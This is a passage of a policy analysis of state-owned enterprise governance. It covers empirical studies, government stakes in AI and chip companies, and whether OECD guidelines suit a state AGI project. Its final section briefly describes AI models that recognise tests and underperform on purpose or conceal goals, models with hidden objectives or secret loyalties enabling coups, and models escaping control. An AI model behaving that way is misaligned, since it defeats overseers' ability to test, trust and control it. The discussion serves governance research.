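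Some companies also avoided the quota by replacing the board with a single director, because the quota did not apply to sole directors. The share of majority-owned companies with a sole director rose from 23 to 38 percent between 2011 and 2018, while it rose from 18 to 22 percent in the other group. Part of the gain could therefore have come from replacing boards with sole directors.

### Brazil's law and its governance scores

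In *Monitoring the Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, Coelho, Teodorovicz and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of Brazil's 2016 law, which set a waiting period for party figures that Lula's allies later challenged in court. They followed 182 federal, state and municipal companies from 2011 to 2020. The law's stricter rules on audit and appointments applied only to companies with annual revenue above 90 million reais, so the researchers compared companies above and below that threshold.

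The law had no clear effect on profit. Return on assets rose by 2.3 points more in the larger companies, but chance could easily explain that difference, and profit margins hardly changed. Revenue per worker also rose faster in the larger companies, but it had already been doing so before 2016, so the law does not explain the increase.

The study compares large companies with small ones because Brazil had too few companies close to the revenue line to compare only those. A closer comparison would have been better, since a company with revenue of 91 million reais is probably much like one with 89 million. The study also misses any benefit from the parts of the law that applied to every company.

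A second comparison was more encouraging. In 2017 the federal government began scoring its own companies on governance, with government staff and independent auditors checking the documents behind each score. The average score rose from 4.1 out of 10 in the first round to 8.5 in the fourth. Coelho and colleagues found that return on assets rose four to five percentage points more in federal companies than in similar state and municipal ones, which were not scored. This is a large effect, since the average return in federal companies over the whole period was below 1 percent.

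The "federal" label was assigned to companies at random 1,000 times to check whether the result could be luck, and only 3.6 percent of these trials produced a larger effect. The result also held when any one company was dropped, so it does not depend on a giant such as Petrobras.

But these checks cannot rule out some other change that affected all federal companies at once. Brazil changed president in 2016, and the new government may have asked its companies for more profit. The study also counts the effect from 2016, although scoring began only in November 2017. Coelho and colleagues also review a 2021 study of 46 federal companies, in which Cunha and colleagues found no significant link between a company's score and its financial results.

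If the scores did help, they support the OECD's "informed and active owner" more than independent boards, because the owner asked for documents, checked them and then repeated the process. Without this kind of monitoring, the rules on who could sit on a board had no measurable effect on profit, though they may have had other benefits.

Investors seem to have valued Brazil's law on state-owned enterprises. *The Impacts of the State-Owned Enterprises Law on the Brazilian Stock Market*, a study of 107 listed companies, found unusually high share returns after events that strengthened governance. The study covers short periods around each event, so slow changes in the economy are unlikely to explain the result. But share prices reflect what shareholders expect to gain. They might rise simply because investors think the government will find it harder to make an oil company sell fuel cheaply, which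 would benefit shareholders at drivers' expense.

### State and private companies across 88 countries

*Governance and State-Owned Enterprises*, a 2019 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Baum, Hackney and colleagues, compared state and private companies in 88 countries. Private companies generally did better, but where corruption was low, state companies in mining, energy, water and transport did as well as private ones. State ownership may therefore do little harm to performance in a country that controls corruption. But countries with little corruption also tend to be richer and have better courts, so the comparison cannot show that a corrupt country would get the same results by changing its boards.

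The same paper examined specific reforms of state companies in 31 countries with IMF programmes and found that performance, especially productivity, improved afterwards. This is closer to a test of policy because it tracks results after particular changes. But governments usually turn to the IMF in a crisis, when company results are unusually bad and likely to recover anyway. The programmes also tend to change budgets, prices and subsidies at the same time, and an electricity company can do better regardless of who is on its board if its customers start paying their bills.

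### Profit, jobs, services and corruption

A board can improve one outcome while worsening another, so the table shows what the four company-level studies found on each. "Not tested" means that a study did not estimate an effect on that outcome.

| Study and change | Profit | Revenue per worker | Employment | Quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menozzi and colleagues: one more connected director | 0.4 points lower | Not tested | 1.9 percent higher | Not tested |
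| Fan and colleagues: an official as chief executive | Margin on sales 1.6 points lower | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Baltrunaite and colleagues: fewer politicians and more women | About 1 point higher | No clear change | Not tested | Higher |
| Coelho and colleagues: stricter rules for large companies | No clear change | No reliable effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coelho and colleagues: federal governance scores | 4 to 5 points higher | No clear change | Not tested | Not tested |

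Profit is the easiest outcome to measure and probably the most misleading for a monopoly. A water company with €100 million in revenue can raise its prices by 5 percent and earn almost €5 million more, because its customers can't switch to another supplier. Its revenue per worker also rises by about 5 percent, although nobody has worked any better. A board that resists a mayor's demand for low prices may be protecting the company's finances or exploiting households.

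The Italian evidence on service quality is reassuring. After the laws, quality improved more in regions and services where majority-owned companies were common than where they were less common. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest but useful gain. Baltrunaite and colleagues measured quality using people's satisfaction with local transport, waste collection, electricity, gas and water, along with harder figures such as water-pipe leaks and the amount of waste recycled. Higher prices are also unlikely to explain the extra profit, since revenue per worker did not rise. The evidence on service quality is thinner than that on profit because it comes from about 100 combinations of region and service instead of thousands of companies.

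A 2018 World Bank study by Heo, reviewed by Coelho and colleagues, found a sharper trade-off among 320 Korean state enterprises. Those that had been turned into companies had more satisfied customers but did worse on some other measures. The study covered only one year, so it cannot show what caused either difference.

Extra jobs are hard to judge as well. Ten more workers at an Italian utility could be a waste of money, a reward for the mayor's supporters or a sensible response to local unemployment, and the payroll would look the same in each case. Voters could judge the jobs more easily if the town paid for them openly, as with the railway branch line.

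None of the studies in the table measured corruption inside companies, which is a serious gap because preventing it is one of the main reasons for insulating boards. Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that Brazil's reforms may have reduced misconduct that they could not observe. Survey evidence suggests that such misconduct is common. Baum and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 42 percent of respondents from state companies reported corrupt or irregular practices in their company during the previous three years. They also cite research showing that Chinese state companies' shares rose relative to other shares within days of the announcement of a 2012 anti-corruption campaign. Investors evidently thought that corruption was costing these companies money, but the campaign worked through investigators rather than boards.

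### Is the state an ordinary shareholder?

Most of this research judges boards mainly by financial results, and critics of the OECD model object to that standard. In *Governance Challenges of Listed State-Owned Enterprises Around the World*, Milhaupt and Pargendler (2017) compared eight countries, including Norway, Brazil, Singapore and China. They criticised the prescriptions of the OECD and other international agencies and proposed their own. A single template probably wouldn't suit such different countries.

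A government usually owns a power grid or a shipyard because it wants something that private owners would not provide. If it wanted only a good return, it could buy a spread of private shares and leave the companies alone. When it tells a state-owned company's board to act like a private one, the directors may treat the government's original goal as an unwelcome expense. Milhaupt's *The State as Owner* describes a "serious tension" in China, where the party-state wants both to use its companies for social and industrial policy and to fix their governance. Reforms that keep officials out of a company's decisions may also prevent them from using it for policy.

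Defenders of state ownership as a tool of development, such as the economist Ha-Joon Chang, point to companies like the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. The government founded it in 1968, when foreign lenders doubted that a poor country could run a modern steel mill profitably. A board that put commercial returns first might have agreed with the lenders. POSCO became one of the world's most efficient steel producers while the state still controlled it. In a 2020 World Bank study that Coelho and colleagues quote, Foster and Rana found that some of the best power sectors in developing countries had followed the market reforms of the 1990s, while others had kept "a dominant and competent state-owned utility, guided by strong policy objectives".

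These examples support setting policy goals more than political interference. POSCO's founding head, Park Tae-joon, had the president's backing to refuse politicians who wanted favours from the company. The government set an ambitious goal and protected the managers who had to reach it, which is close to what the OECD recommends. But the protection depended on the president instead of a rule, so a country with a less determined president could not have relied on it. The examples also leave out failures, such as the many government-built steel mills that lost money for decades.

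The OECD's model does not require the state to care only about profit. *State-Owned Enterprises and Corruption*, an OECD report, describes the benefits of state ownership as "economic, political and social", and the guidelines allow policy tasks that the state sets and funds openly. Setting a task openly also makes favouritism easier to detect. For example, a shipyard with a published target for training apprentices could not use that target to justify hiring the minister's nephew as a consultant.

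In practice, the commercial side of the model often gets more attention. *The State of Governance at State-Owned Enterprises*, Wong's paper for the World Bank Group, names three areas for improvement: professional ownership, a stronger commercial orientation and more independent boards. A government could make progress in all three without knowing whether its companies were achieving the policy goals for which it owned them.

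The OECD's answer also works better for some goals than others. A government can estimate what it costs to keep a railway branch line open and ask other operators for a price. It cannot do this for a new industry, because nobody knows in advance what the work will cost, how long it will take or what other companies will learn from it. A state that insists on a precise figure first may never build the steel mill, but if it promises to cover whatever the company spends, the managers have little reason to control costs.

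Paying in stages would help. The government could fund the first furnace, publish what it expects the mill to achieve, and decide on the second furnace only after outside engineers have reported on the first. The board would be free to choose the equipment, suppliers and staff. Ministers would have to decide in public whether the next stage was worth the money, which would make it harder for them to keep a failing project going by quietly appointing a friend to the board.

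## What governments own and control in AI and chip companies today

The OECD guidelines apply only to companies that a state owns or controls, and private investors own most of the leading AI developers. But governments have become more involved in the industry. The United States is a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, senior members of the Saudi and Abu Dhabi ruling families chair their states' main AI companies, and China has a small stake with special rights in a subsidiary of ByteDance. The US government has influenced what OpenAI and Anthropic release and research, but has only discussed taking shares in such companies.

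### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, just under 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. It paid with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories, and the rest from a programme to make chips for the military.

Intel described the investment as passive. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year warrant to buy about 5 percent more of the company at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel comes to own less than 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies.

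The government's voting promise guards against politicians putting friends on Intel's board, but it also makes the directors harder for other shareholders to defeat. If all shares are voted and the government backs the directors with its 10 percent, opponents need about 56 percent of the remaining shares to win, instead of just over half. The OECD wants the state to be an informed and active owner, but the government has given up most of its say in advance.

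The warrant directly affects one strategic decision, whether Intel sells its foundry business. At Intel's share price in early November 2026, about $55, the right to buy 5 percent of the company at $20 would be worth roughly $8 billion, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. The board can still sell the business, but it would have to count this as part of the cost. That is a strong deterrent, though weaker than the veto a golden share might give.

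The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). Its percentage stake has probably fallen slightly too, because Intel has sold new shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia since the deal.

At the November value, a 1 percent rise in Intel's share price adds $240 million to the value of the government's holding. The government can influence that price through tariffs, export licences and military orders. The Department of Commerce, which negotiated the deal, also awards CHIPS Act grants and licenses exports of advanced chips, including those of Intel's competitors. A competitor that is refused a licence could reasonably wonder whether the department was protecting its investment.

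#### How the government obtained the shares

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes documents from a shareholder lawsuit that WIRED reported in November. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A summary for the directors recorded that the board could refuse, but with consequences the lawyer could not predict. The lawyer also suggested that the government's goodwill could help Intel, for example in winning business.

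Intel's board minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder has sued, alleging that they gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Even if the shareholder is right, Intel would probably not count as an SOE. The government has a 10 percent stake, far from a majority of the votes, and cannot appoint the chief executive or any directors. Earlier that August, President Donald Trump had publicly called on the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but Tan kept the job after meeting Trump at the White House. That pressure on the board came before the government owned any shares, so it depended on the state's power as a source of grants and customers, which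 the government would have had without a stake.

Because Intel is not an SOE, the US government is not expected under the guidelines to publish its reasons for owning the shares or to separate its roles as shareholder and regulator. A state can therefore have most of the conflicts of interest that the energy ministry has in the power company example, without any of the duties that the OECD attaches to ownership.

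### Proposals for a public stake in AI developers

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might also take shares in leading AI developers. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Under one proposal, in which Anthropic was not taking part, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half, and that no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer.

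In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the talks and that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). There is no public sign that the talks have led to a deal.

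OpenAI was seeking new funding in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). At that valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $70 billion, but it would not give the government control if the shares carried ordinary votes and no other rights.

Sanders's proposal is harder to classify. Half of the votes is not a majority, but the other shareholders could block the government only if they all voted against it, so the state would have control in practice. If the shares carried no votes, the public could receive half of the company's profits without any control. A 5 percent stake could bring control if it came with the right to appoint the chief executive. Politicians have mostly discussed the percentage, which determines how much money the public would receive but not who would run the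 company.

A donated stake would also create a conflict of interest, even if the shares carried no votes. The government would own part of a company whose products it may have to restrict, and strict rules would reduce the value of its shares. OpenAI would be giving shares to its own regulator. The fund could reduce the conflict by holding shares in many companies, or by giving them to a body with no role in AI policy, but it could not easily remove the government's interest in the industry's overall profits.

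### Humain, MGX and G42

Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have gone much further than the United States in owning and controlling AI companies. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, which builds data centres and AI models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, launched Humain in May 2025 as its chair. In October 2025 PIF and Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, agreed on terms for Aramco to take a significant minority stake in Humain.

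Humain clearly meets the OECD control test. PIF was to keep a majority under the agreement with Aramco. The state also controls both shareholders, which count as one owner under the test, so the result doesn't depend on how they divide the shares.

Guideline VI.E recommends keeping politicians, including heads of government, off the boards of state companies. Saudi Arabia does almost the opposite with Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, its owner PIF, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which makes AI policy and enforces the data protection law. If Humain wanted to use patients' records to train a medical model, he would chair the company making the request, the fund that stood to profit and the authority supervising the use of the data.

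As Saudi Arabia's prime minister, Humain's chair can settle disputes between the ministries that provide the land, electricity, imported chips and large sums of money an AI data centre needs. It is also clear who is responsible for the company. But a director who thinks a data centre will lose money has to tell the head of government, and cannot appeal to any minister, owner or regulator above him. Saudi Arabia is not an OECD member, so it has made no commitment through the organisation to avoid this arrangement.

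Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs both of Abu Dhabi's main AI companies. G42 develops AI and runs data centres. MGX is an investment company that Abu Dhabi launched in March 2024 with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. The OECD's list of excluded officials does not include national security advisers, but Guideline VI.E is meant to keep people off a company's board if they have the kind of influence over it that someone who directs AI policy has over an AI company.

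MGX almost certainly counts as an SOE, although its exact ownership is not public. It has invested in OpenAI, so the government of Abu Dhabi has an indirect interest in the company, while the US government is still discussing one. Nothing public suggests that MGX's minority investment gives it control of OpenAI.

Control of G42 is harder to establish. Mubadala and private investors own parts of it. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and put its president, Brad Smith, on the board. Press reports generally describe Sheikh Tahnoon as controlling the company, but G42 has not published a full account of who holds its votes.

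G42 is probably an SOE if the sheikh holds his shares for the government or can use public office to direct the company, but it might not be if he holds them as a private investor. The guidelines assume that a ruler's money is separate from the state's, which outsiders may be unable to check in a monarchy. It seems reasonable to treat G42 as state-controlled for practical purposes, since its chair makes AI policy, a state fund owns shares in it and Abu Dhabi's government is an important customer.

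Singapore also puts an investment company, Temasek, between the government and its businesses, but the finance minister does not chair it and cannot change its directors without the President's agreement. Abu Dhabi has neither of these limits.

### China's special share in ByteDance

The Chinese government can influence a technology company through a small shareholding. ByteDance, a private company, owns the video app Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok) and the AI chatbot Doubao. In April 2021 a state-backed company took a 1 percent stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese services. One of the state-backed company's investors is a fund that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, helped set up.

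The state investor gained the right to appoint one of the ByteDance subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation. An ordinary shareholder with 1 percent could not expect to elect a director. According to press accounts of the subsidiary's rules, Wu had a say in its strategy, investment plans, senior appointments and content control. ByteDance has said that Chinese licensing rules required the arrangement and that it does not affect the group's business outside China.

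Chinese officials call such holdings special management shares, and foreign commentators usually call them golden shares. Whether this one amounts to control depends on what Wu can block. With one vote in three, he cannot pass a decision alone. But if the subsidiary needs his consent to choose its chief editor or change what its recommendation system promotes, he has a veto over the core of its business, which could be enough for control.

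Under the guidelines, control "should be identified at each layer" of a corporate group, so the state could control the Beijing subsidiary without controlling the parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and mostly owned by international investors, the founders and employees. The 1 percent stake does not make the whole of ByteDance state-owned. It is also a poor measure of the government's power over the group, because ByteDance could not operate in China without government licences.

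The separation of roles is weaker here than at Intel. The internet regulator is connected to the investor that chooses a director, and it also supervises the content that this director helps to oversee. Regulators usually learn only what a company reports or what inspectors find, but this one can also expect to hear about a new product when the board discusses it, before any rule requires disclosure.

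### The White House Accord

The US government has also tried to change how AI companies govern themselves without buying shares or passing a law. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reported that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

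*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The director speaks for agencies that want to use AI, and the chairman heads an agency that enforces competition and consumer law, so the task force represents both a potential customer and a regulator when it meets the companies.

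The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it plans to introduce technical controls. These controls should, among other things, stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

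These steps resemble what the OECD asks of state companies, which should have independent external audits and boards that oversee risk. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no audit a year later. Each company also hires its own auditor. Companies do the same for their financial accounts, but the law sets the deadline for those audits and the auditors follow common standards.

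The Accord is a voluntary agreement between a president and six companies. It does not give the government control of the companies, and it isn't regulation in the usual sense. The government cannot use it to choose their directors or chief executives, and a company does not break the law by missing a date it agreed to. The Accord's influence depends on what the companies think will happen to them if they ignore it.

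### Model releases and cryptography research

In June 2026, BNN Bloomberg reported, a government order to keep Anthropic's technology away from foreign nationals led the company to suspend access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June.

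The order to Anthropic looks like regulation, since it resembles the export controls that governments have long placed on sensitive technology. OpenAI's delay is harder to classify because the government only made a request. A company can challenge an order in court, but not a request it chose to follow. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid a dispute with Washington.

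The OECD definition also covers a state that can "control the material decision-making of the enterprise through other means". The release date of a company's main product is a material decision. If the government decided the date of every major release, one could fairly argue that it controlled the company, regardless of how many shares it owned. A single delay is much weaker evidence. Even so, with this request the administration influenced OpenAI's business more directly than its 10 percent stake in Intel entitles it to influence Intel's.

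In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive communications and intercepts those of other countries, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would co-ordinate with it.

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and had since consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, and the White House gave a similar assessment after meeting the companies on 3 December. Both companies plan to move their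 systems to newer forms of cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The statement announced no pause. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies were restricting access to the research, which is a narrower step. The companies also defended the testing because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and noted that laboratories outside the United States do such work too. The public cannot tell whether the companies refused the NSA's request or privately agreed to part of it.

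If the newspaper's account is correct, the NSA asked two private companies to stop a line of research and told them how it would like the rest staffed. Under Guideline II.B, a government should not normally give such detailed instructions even to a company it owns. The NSA had an unusually good reason, since a published attack could expose bank transfers, medical records and military messages before anyone had replaced the old cryptography. But its request became public only through a newspaper, whereas a Canadian cabinet that wanted the same thing from an ordinary Crown corporation could issue a directive and would have to lay a copy before Parliament.

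The NSA's request does not make OpenAI or Anthropic a state-owned enterprise. It concerned one area of research, and the NSA has no known power to replace managers who refuse. The companies' published position also differs from what the agency reportedly wanted, which suggests they kept at least some freedom to decide.

### Which companies meet the control test

The table applies the OECD's definition to each case as of early December 2026. The answers for MGX, G42 and the ByteDance subsidiary are judgements, because their full ownership or voting arrangements are not public.

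| Company | State's stake | State's rights or role on the board | Does the state also regulate or buy? | Control test met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | United States: just under 10 percent at the time of the deal | No seat; it votes with the board, with limited exceptions | Both | No |
| OpenAI | United States: none known; 5 percent under discussion in July | None | Both | No |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia: majority, through PIF | The crown prince and prime minister is chair | Both | Yes |
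| MGX | Abu Dhabi: exact share not public | The national security adviser is chair | Regulates | Almost certainly |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi: partly through Mubadala; full ownership not public | The national security adviser is chair | Both | Probably |
| ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary | China: 1 percent | One of three directors | Regulates | Unclear; it depends on the director's vetoes |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, under the Accord | United States: none known | None | Both | No |

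## Whether the OECD model suits state oversight of an AGI project

Researchers have published several designs for a government-led AGI project, and some of them have also warned that such a project could help a small group seize power. The designs draw mostly on nuclear regulators, wartime laboratories and satellite treaties rather than state-owned companies.

### Proposals and warnings

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how the US government could more safely bring AGI development under its own control, but takes no position on whether it should. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. The board would rule on the most dangerous steps, such as training a model with much more computing power or using a new model for research inside the project. Before each of these steps, technical staff would present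 a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to the wider government.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, tentatively proposes a project owned by several democracies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding countries. The project would pay one or more private companies to develop the AGI. The design copies Intelsat, through which governments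 jointly built a satellite network in the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

Others want a looser role for the state. An article in the Hamiltonian Journal calls for a public-private partnership to develop AGI, built on the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for scientific AI. In *Soft Nationalization*, the research group Convergence Analysis expects Washington to increase its control one policy at a time and to nationalise companies outright only as a last resort. It also distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to corporations with shareholders in many countries, under rules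 set by a government. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both full state ownership and state equity stakes as threats to competition and experimentation.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western development into one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* explains how this could cause harm. A single project could build secret loyalties to one person into its models, and no outside developer would know enough to detect them. Its leaders might keep the best models for themselves, since they would have no competitors for customers. The army and the civil service would also depend on one supplier, so one flaw or one disloyal model could affect both. Forethought also accepts that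 a single project could reduce racing between developers and protect models better against theft.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says a government would probably design an AGI project during a crisis, using whatever plan was available, and calls for someone to prepare a good plan in advance. The OECD guidelines are an obvious candidate because many officials already know them. Their application to an AGI project, here and in the tests and scenarios that follow, is inferred from their text and is not a position of the OECD or Forethought's researchers.

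A government laboratory that built AGI only for the armed forces would probably fall outside the guidelines, because it would perform a function of general government. A state-owned company that sold AI services would fall within them, even if the government were its largest customer. The tests below assume that the project is a company of this kind.

### The assumptions behind the model

#### The owner can set objectives in advance

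A transport minister who asks for 90 percent of trains to run on time understands the service and the consequences of delays. Nobody can describe next year's AI models as precisely. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI is speeding up its own development, and expects this to create problems that existing institutions are not equipped to handle.

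Guideline II.B fits such a company badly. Under the guideline, the state should change its expectations only after a fundamental change of mission, but the danger can change while the mission stays the same. For example, a model that writes software and a model that can shut down a power grid may both be steps towards AGI.

The owner can still rank its priorities in advance, putting safety before speed, and can forbid anyone to use the models for a party's political gain. It can also decide in advance when to review its other objectives, even if it cannot fix the objectives themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical staff to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. If the project's effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, grew tenfold in a year, a report at every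 doubling would give the owner at least three occasions to reconsider, compared with one under New Zealand's yearly statement of corporate intent.

#### Harm is mostly commercial, or a separate regulator handles it

When a state power company is badly run, customers and taxpayers lose money, while a nuclear regulator handles the risk of an accident. Guideline III.A's separation of the state's ownership role from its other roles would be at least as useful for an AGI company. A defence ministry, for example, would be a poor owner because it would also be a major customer with a reason to want models early.

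But a regulator that inspects products before they go on sale could act too late. Someone could steal a model's weights during training, or a model could escape human control while the company was using it only for internal research. The regulator would also need to understand systems that few people outside the company had studied. And it would have a conflict of interest, because it would belong to the same state that profits from the company. Construction Reporter's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership* reports that Bruce Schneier, a fellow at Harvard, saw the same conflict in Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public stakes in AI companies.

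A better regulator would have authority over training as well as sales, its own technical staff inside the company, and a budget that the owner could not cut. It would also need deep access to the models and their training data. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The state could also let private developers continue, which would give the regulator other models for comparison and other places to recruit from. That would reduce the advantages of a single project, but someone would still be able to check it.

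#### The public can follow the company's performance

Under Guideline II.F.4, the owner should compare a company's results with those of similar bodies at home and abroad. If no similar body exists, the owner can compare parts of the company's work. The OECD considers these comparisons especially important for companies without competitors.

An AGI company could publish its spending, its electricity use, the number of security breaches and whether it had followed its own procedures, and the owner could compare most of these with figures from large cloud computing companies. The safety of the models is much harder to measure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes evidence that models can recognise when they are in a test, and may then perform badly on purpose or conceal their goals. A good score could therefore mean that a model is safe or that it behaves differently when tested. Publishing the details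 of a dangerous ability could also help a foreign government or a criminal group copy it.

The state could disclose different amounts to different people. US law already requires something similar for the military. The defence secretary sends Congress a report on the inspector general's findings twice a year, then has 60 days to publish it without the material that threatens national security. For an AGI project, Forethought suggests giving full information to legislators from all the major parties and to expert bodies, and having independent auditors check that the redactions are justified. Without auditors, managers could also redact whatever embarrasses them.

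Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the staff who estimate the danger from those who decide whether to accept it. In 1983, a US National Research Council report on hazardous chemicals urged a clear distinction between these two tasks but did not recommend separating the people, because they need to talk to each other. For an AGI project, separation seems worth the extra meetings, because an engineer who has spent a year on a model, and whose minister is waiting for it, will find it hard to give an honest estimate of the chance that it is dangerous.

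#### Qualified directors without conflicts are available

An AGI project would have more difficulty finding independent directors than a state railway, which can recruit them from foreign railways, airlines and banks. The people who understand frontier AI mostly work for the few companies that build it, often own shares in them, and might join the project themselves.

Nuclear safety offers a precedent for choosing experts. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees US nuclear weapons plants, and by law its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose them. AI has no equivalent list, and researchers disagree about who would belong on one. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. A long publication record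 in machine learning would therefore be poor evidence that someone can judge a safety case.

The same proposal suggests looking for candidates at independent research groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The OECD's definition of independence would be a problem for both. The Center's officials are civil servants, so they could sit on the board but not count as independent. METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, either of which might become the project's contractor.

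The published profile and the open nomination process would need little change for an AGI project. The state would probably have to relax the strict view of conflicts of interest, because a board that excluded everyone with a link to the industry might not notice a misleading safety case. It could require all directors to sell their shares in AI and chip companies, keep a majority of seats for people with no other ties to the industry, and let the remaining directors take part only in decisions that do not affect their former employers. It could also give the board its own technical staff, so that a former judge or hospital director would not have to rely on the company's engineers.

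#### Directors should be loyal to the company

Directors' loyalty to the company protects a state-owned railway from ministers who want favours, but in an AGI company it could lead directors to expose everyone else to too much risk.

Suppose the company is worth €500 billion and would earn €20 billion from releasing a model early, but the release has a 1 percent chance of causing €10 trillion of damage and destroying the company. The company's expected loss is €5 billion, so directors who think only of the company should release the model. Society's expected loss is €100 billion, five times the gain. The threat of lawsuits would not change the directors' calculation much, because the company cannot pay more than it owns.

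The guidelines partly address this problem. Under Guideline VI.A, directors should serve the company and its shareholders while "taking into account the interests of stakeholders", who include affected communities. If the state owns all the shares, a director can also argue that the real shareholder is the public, which would suffer most of the damage. But the minister who represents the public as shareholder may be the person most eager for the release.

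In the law that creates the company, Parliament could require directors to put public safety ahead of the company's interests. Directors who stopped a profitable release on safety grounds would then be doing their duty, and nobody could successfully sue them for the lost revenue. A regulator or auditor would need the right to take directors to court for ignoring this duty, because the owner might approve of the breach and choose not to sue.

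#### The owner can replace the board in time

Arm's-length ownership is tolerable in a democracy partly because the state can replace a board that fails. Replacing a board usually takes weeks. Poland's government replaced the supervisory board of Orlen, the fuel company, 55 days after taking office. In that time, an AGI company could train a dangerous model or copy it to thousands of computers, and a new board could not undo the damage.

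Dismissing the chief executive may also stop working. A dismissed railway chief executive loses power because the staff stop obeying. If AI systems did most of a company's work and were secretly loyal to its former chief executive, dismissal would change little. Forethought observes that governments also rely on people refusing unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and that AI could remove this check.

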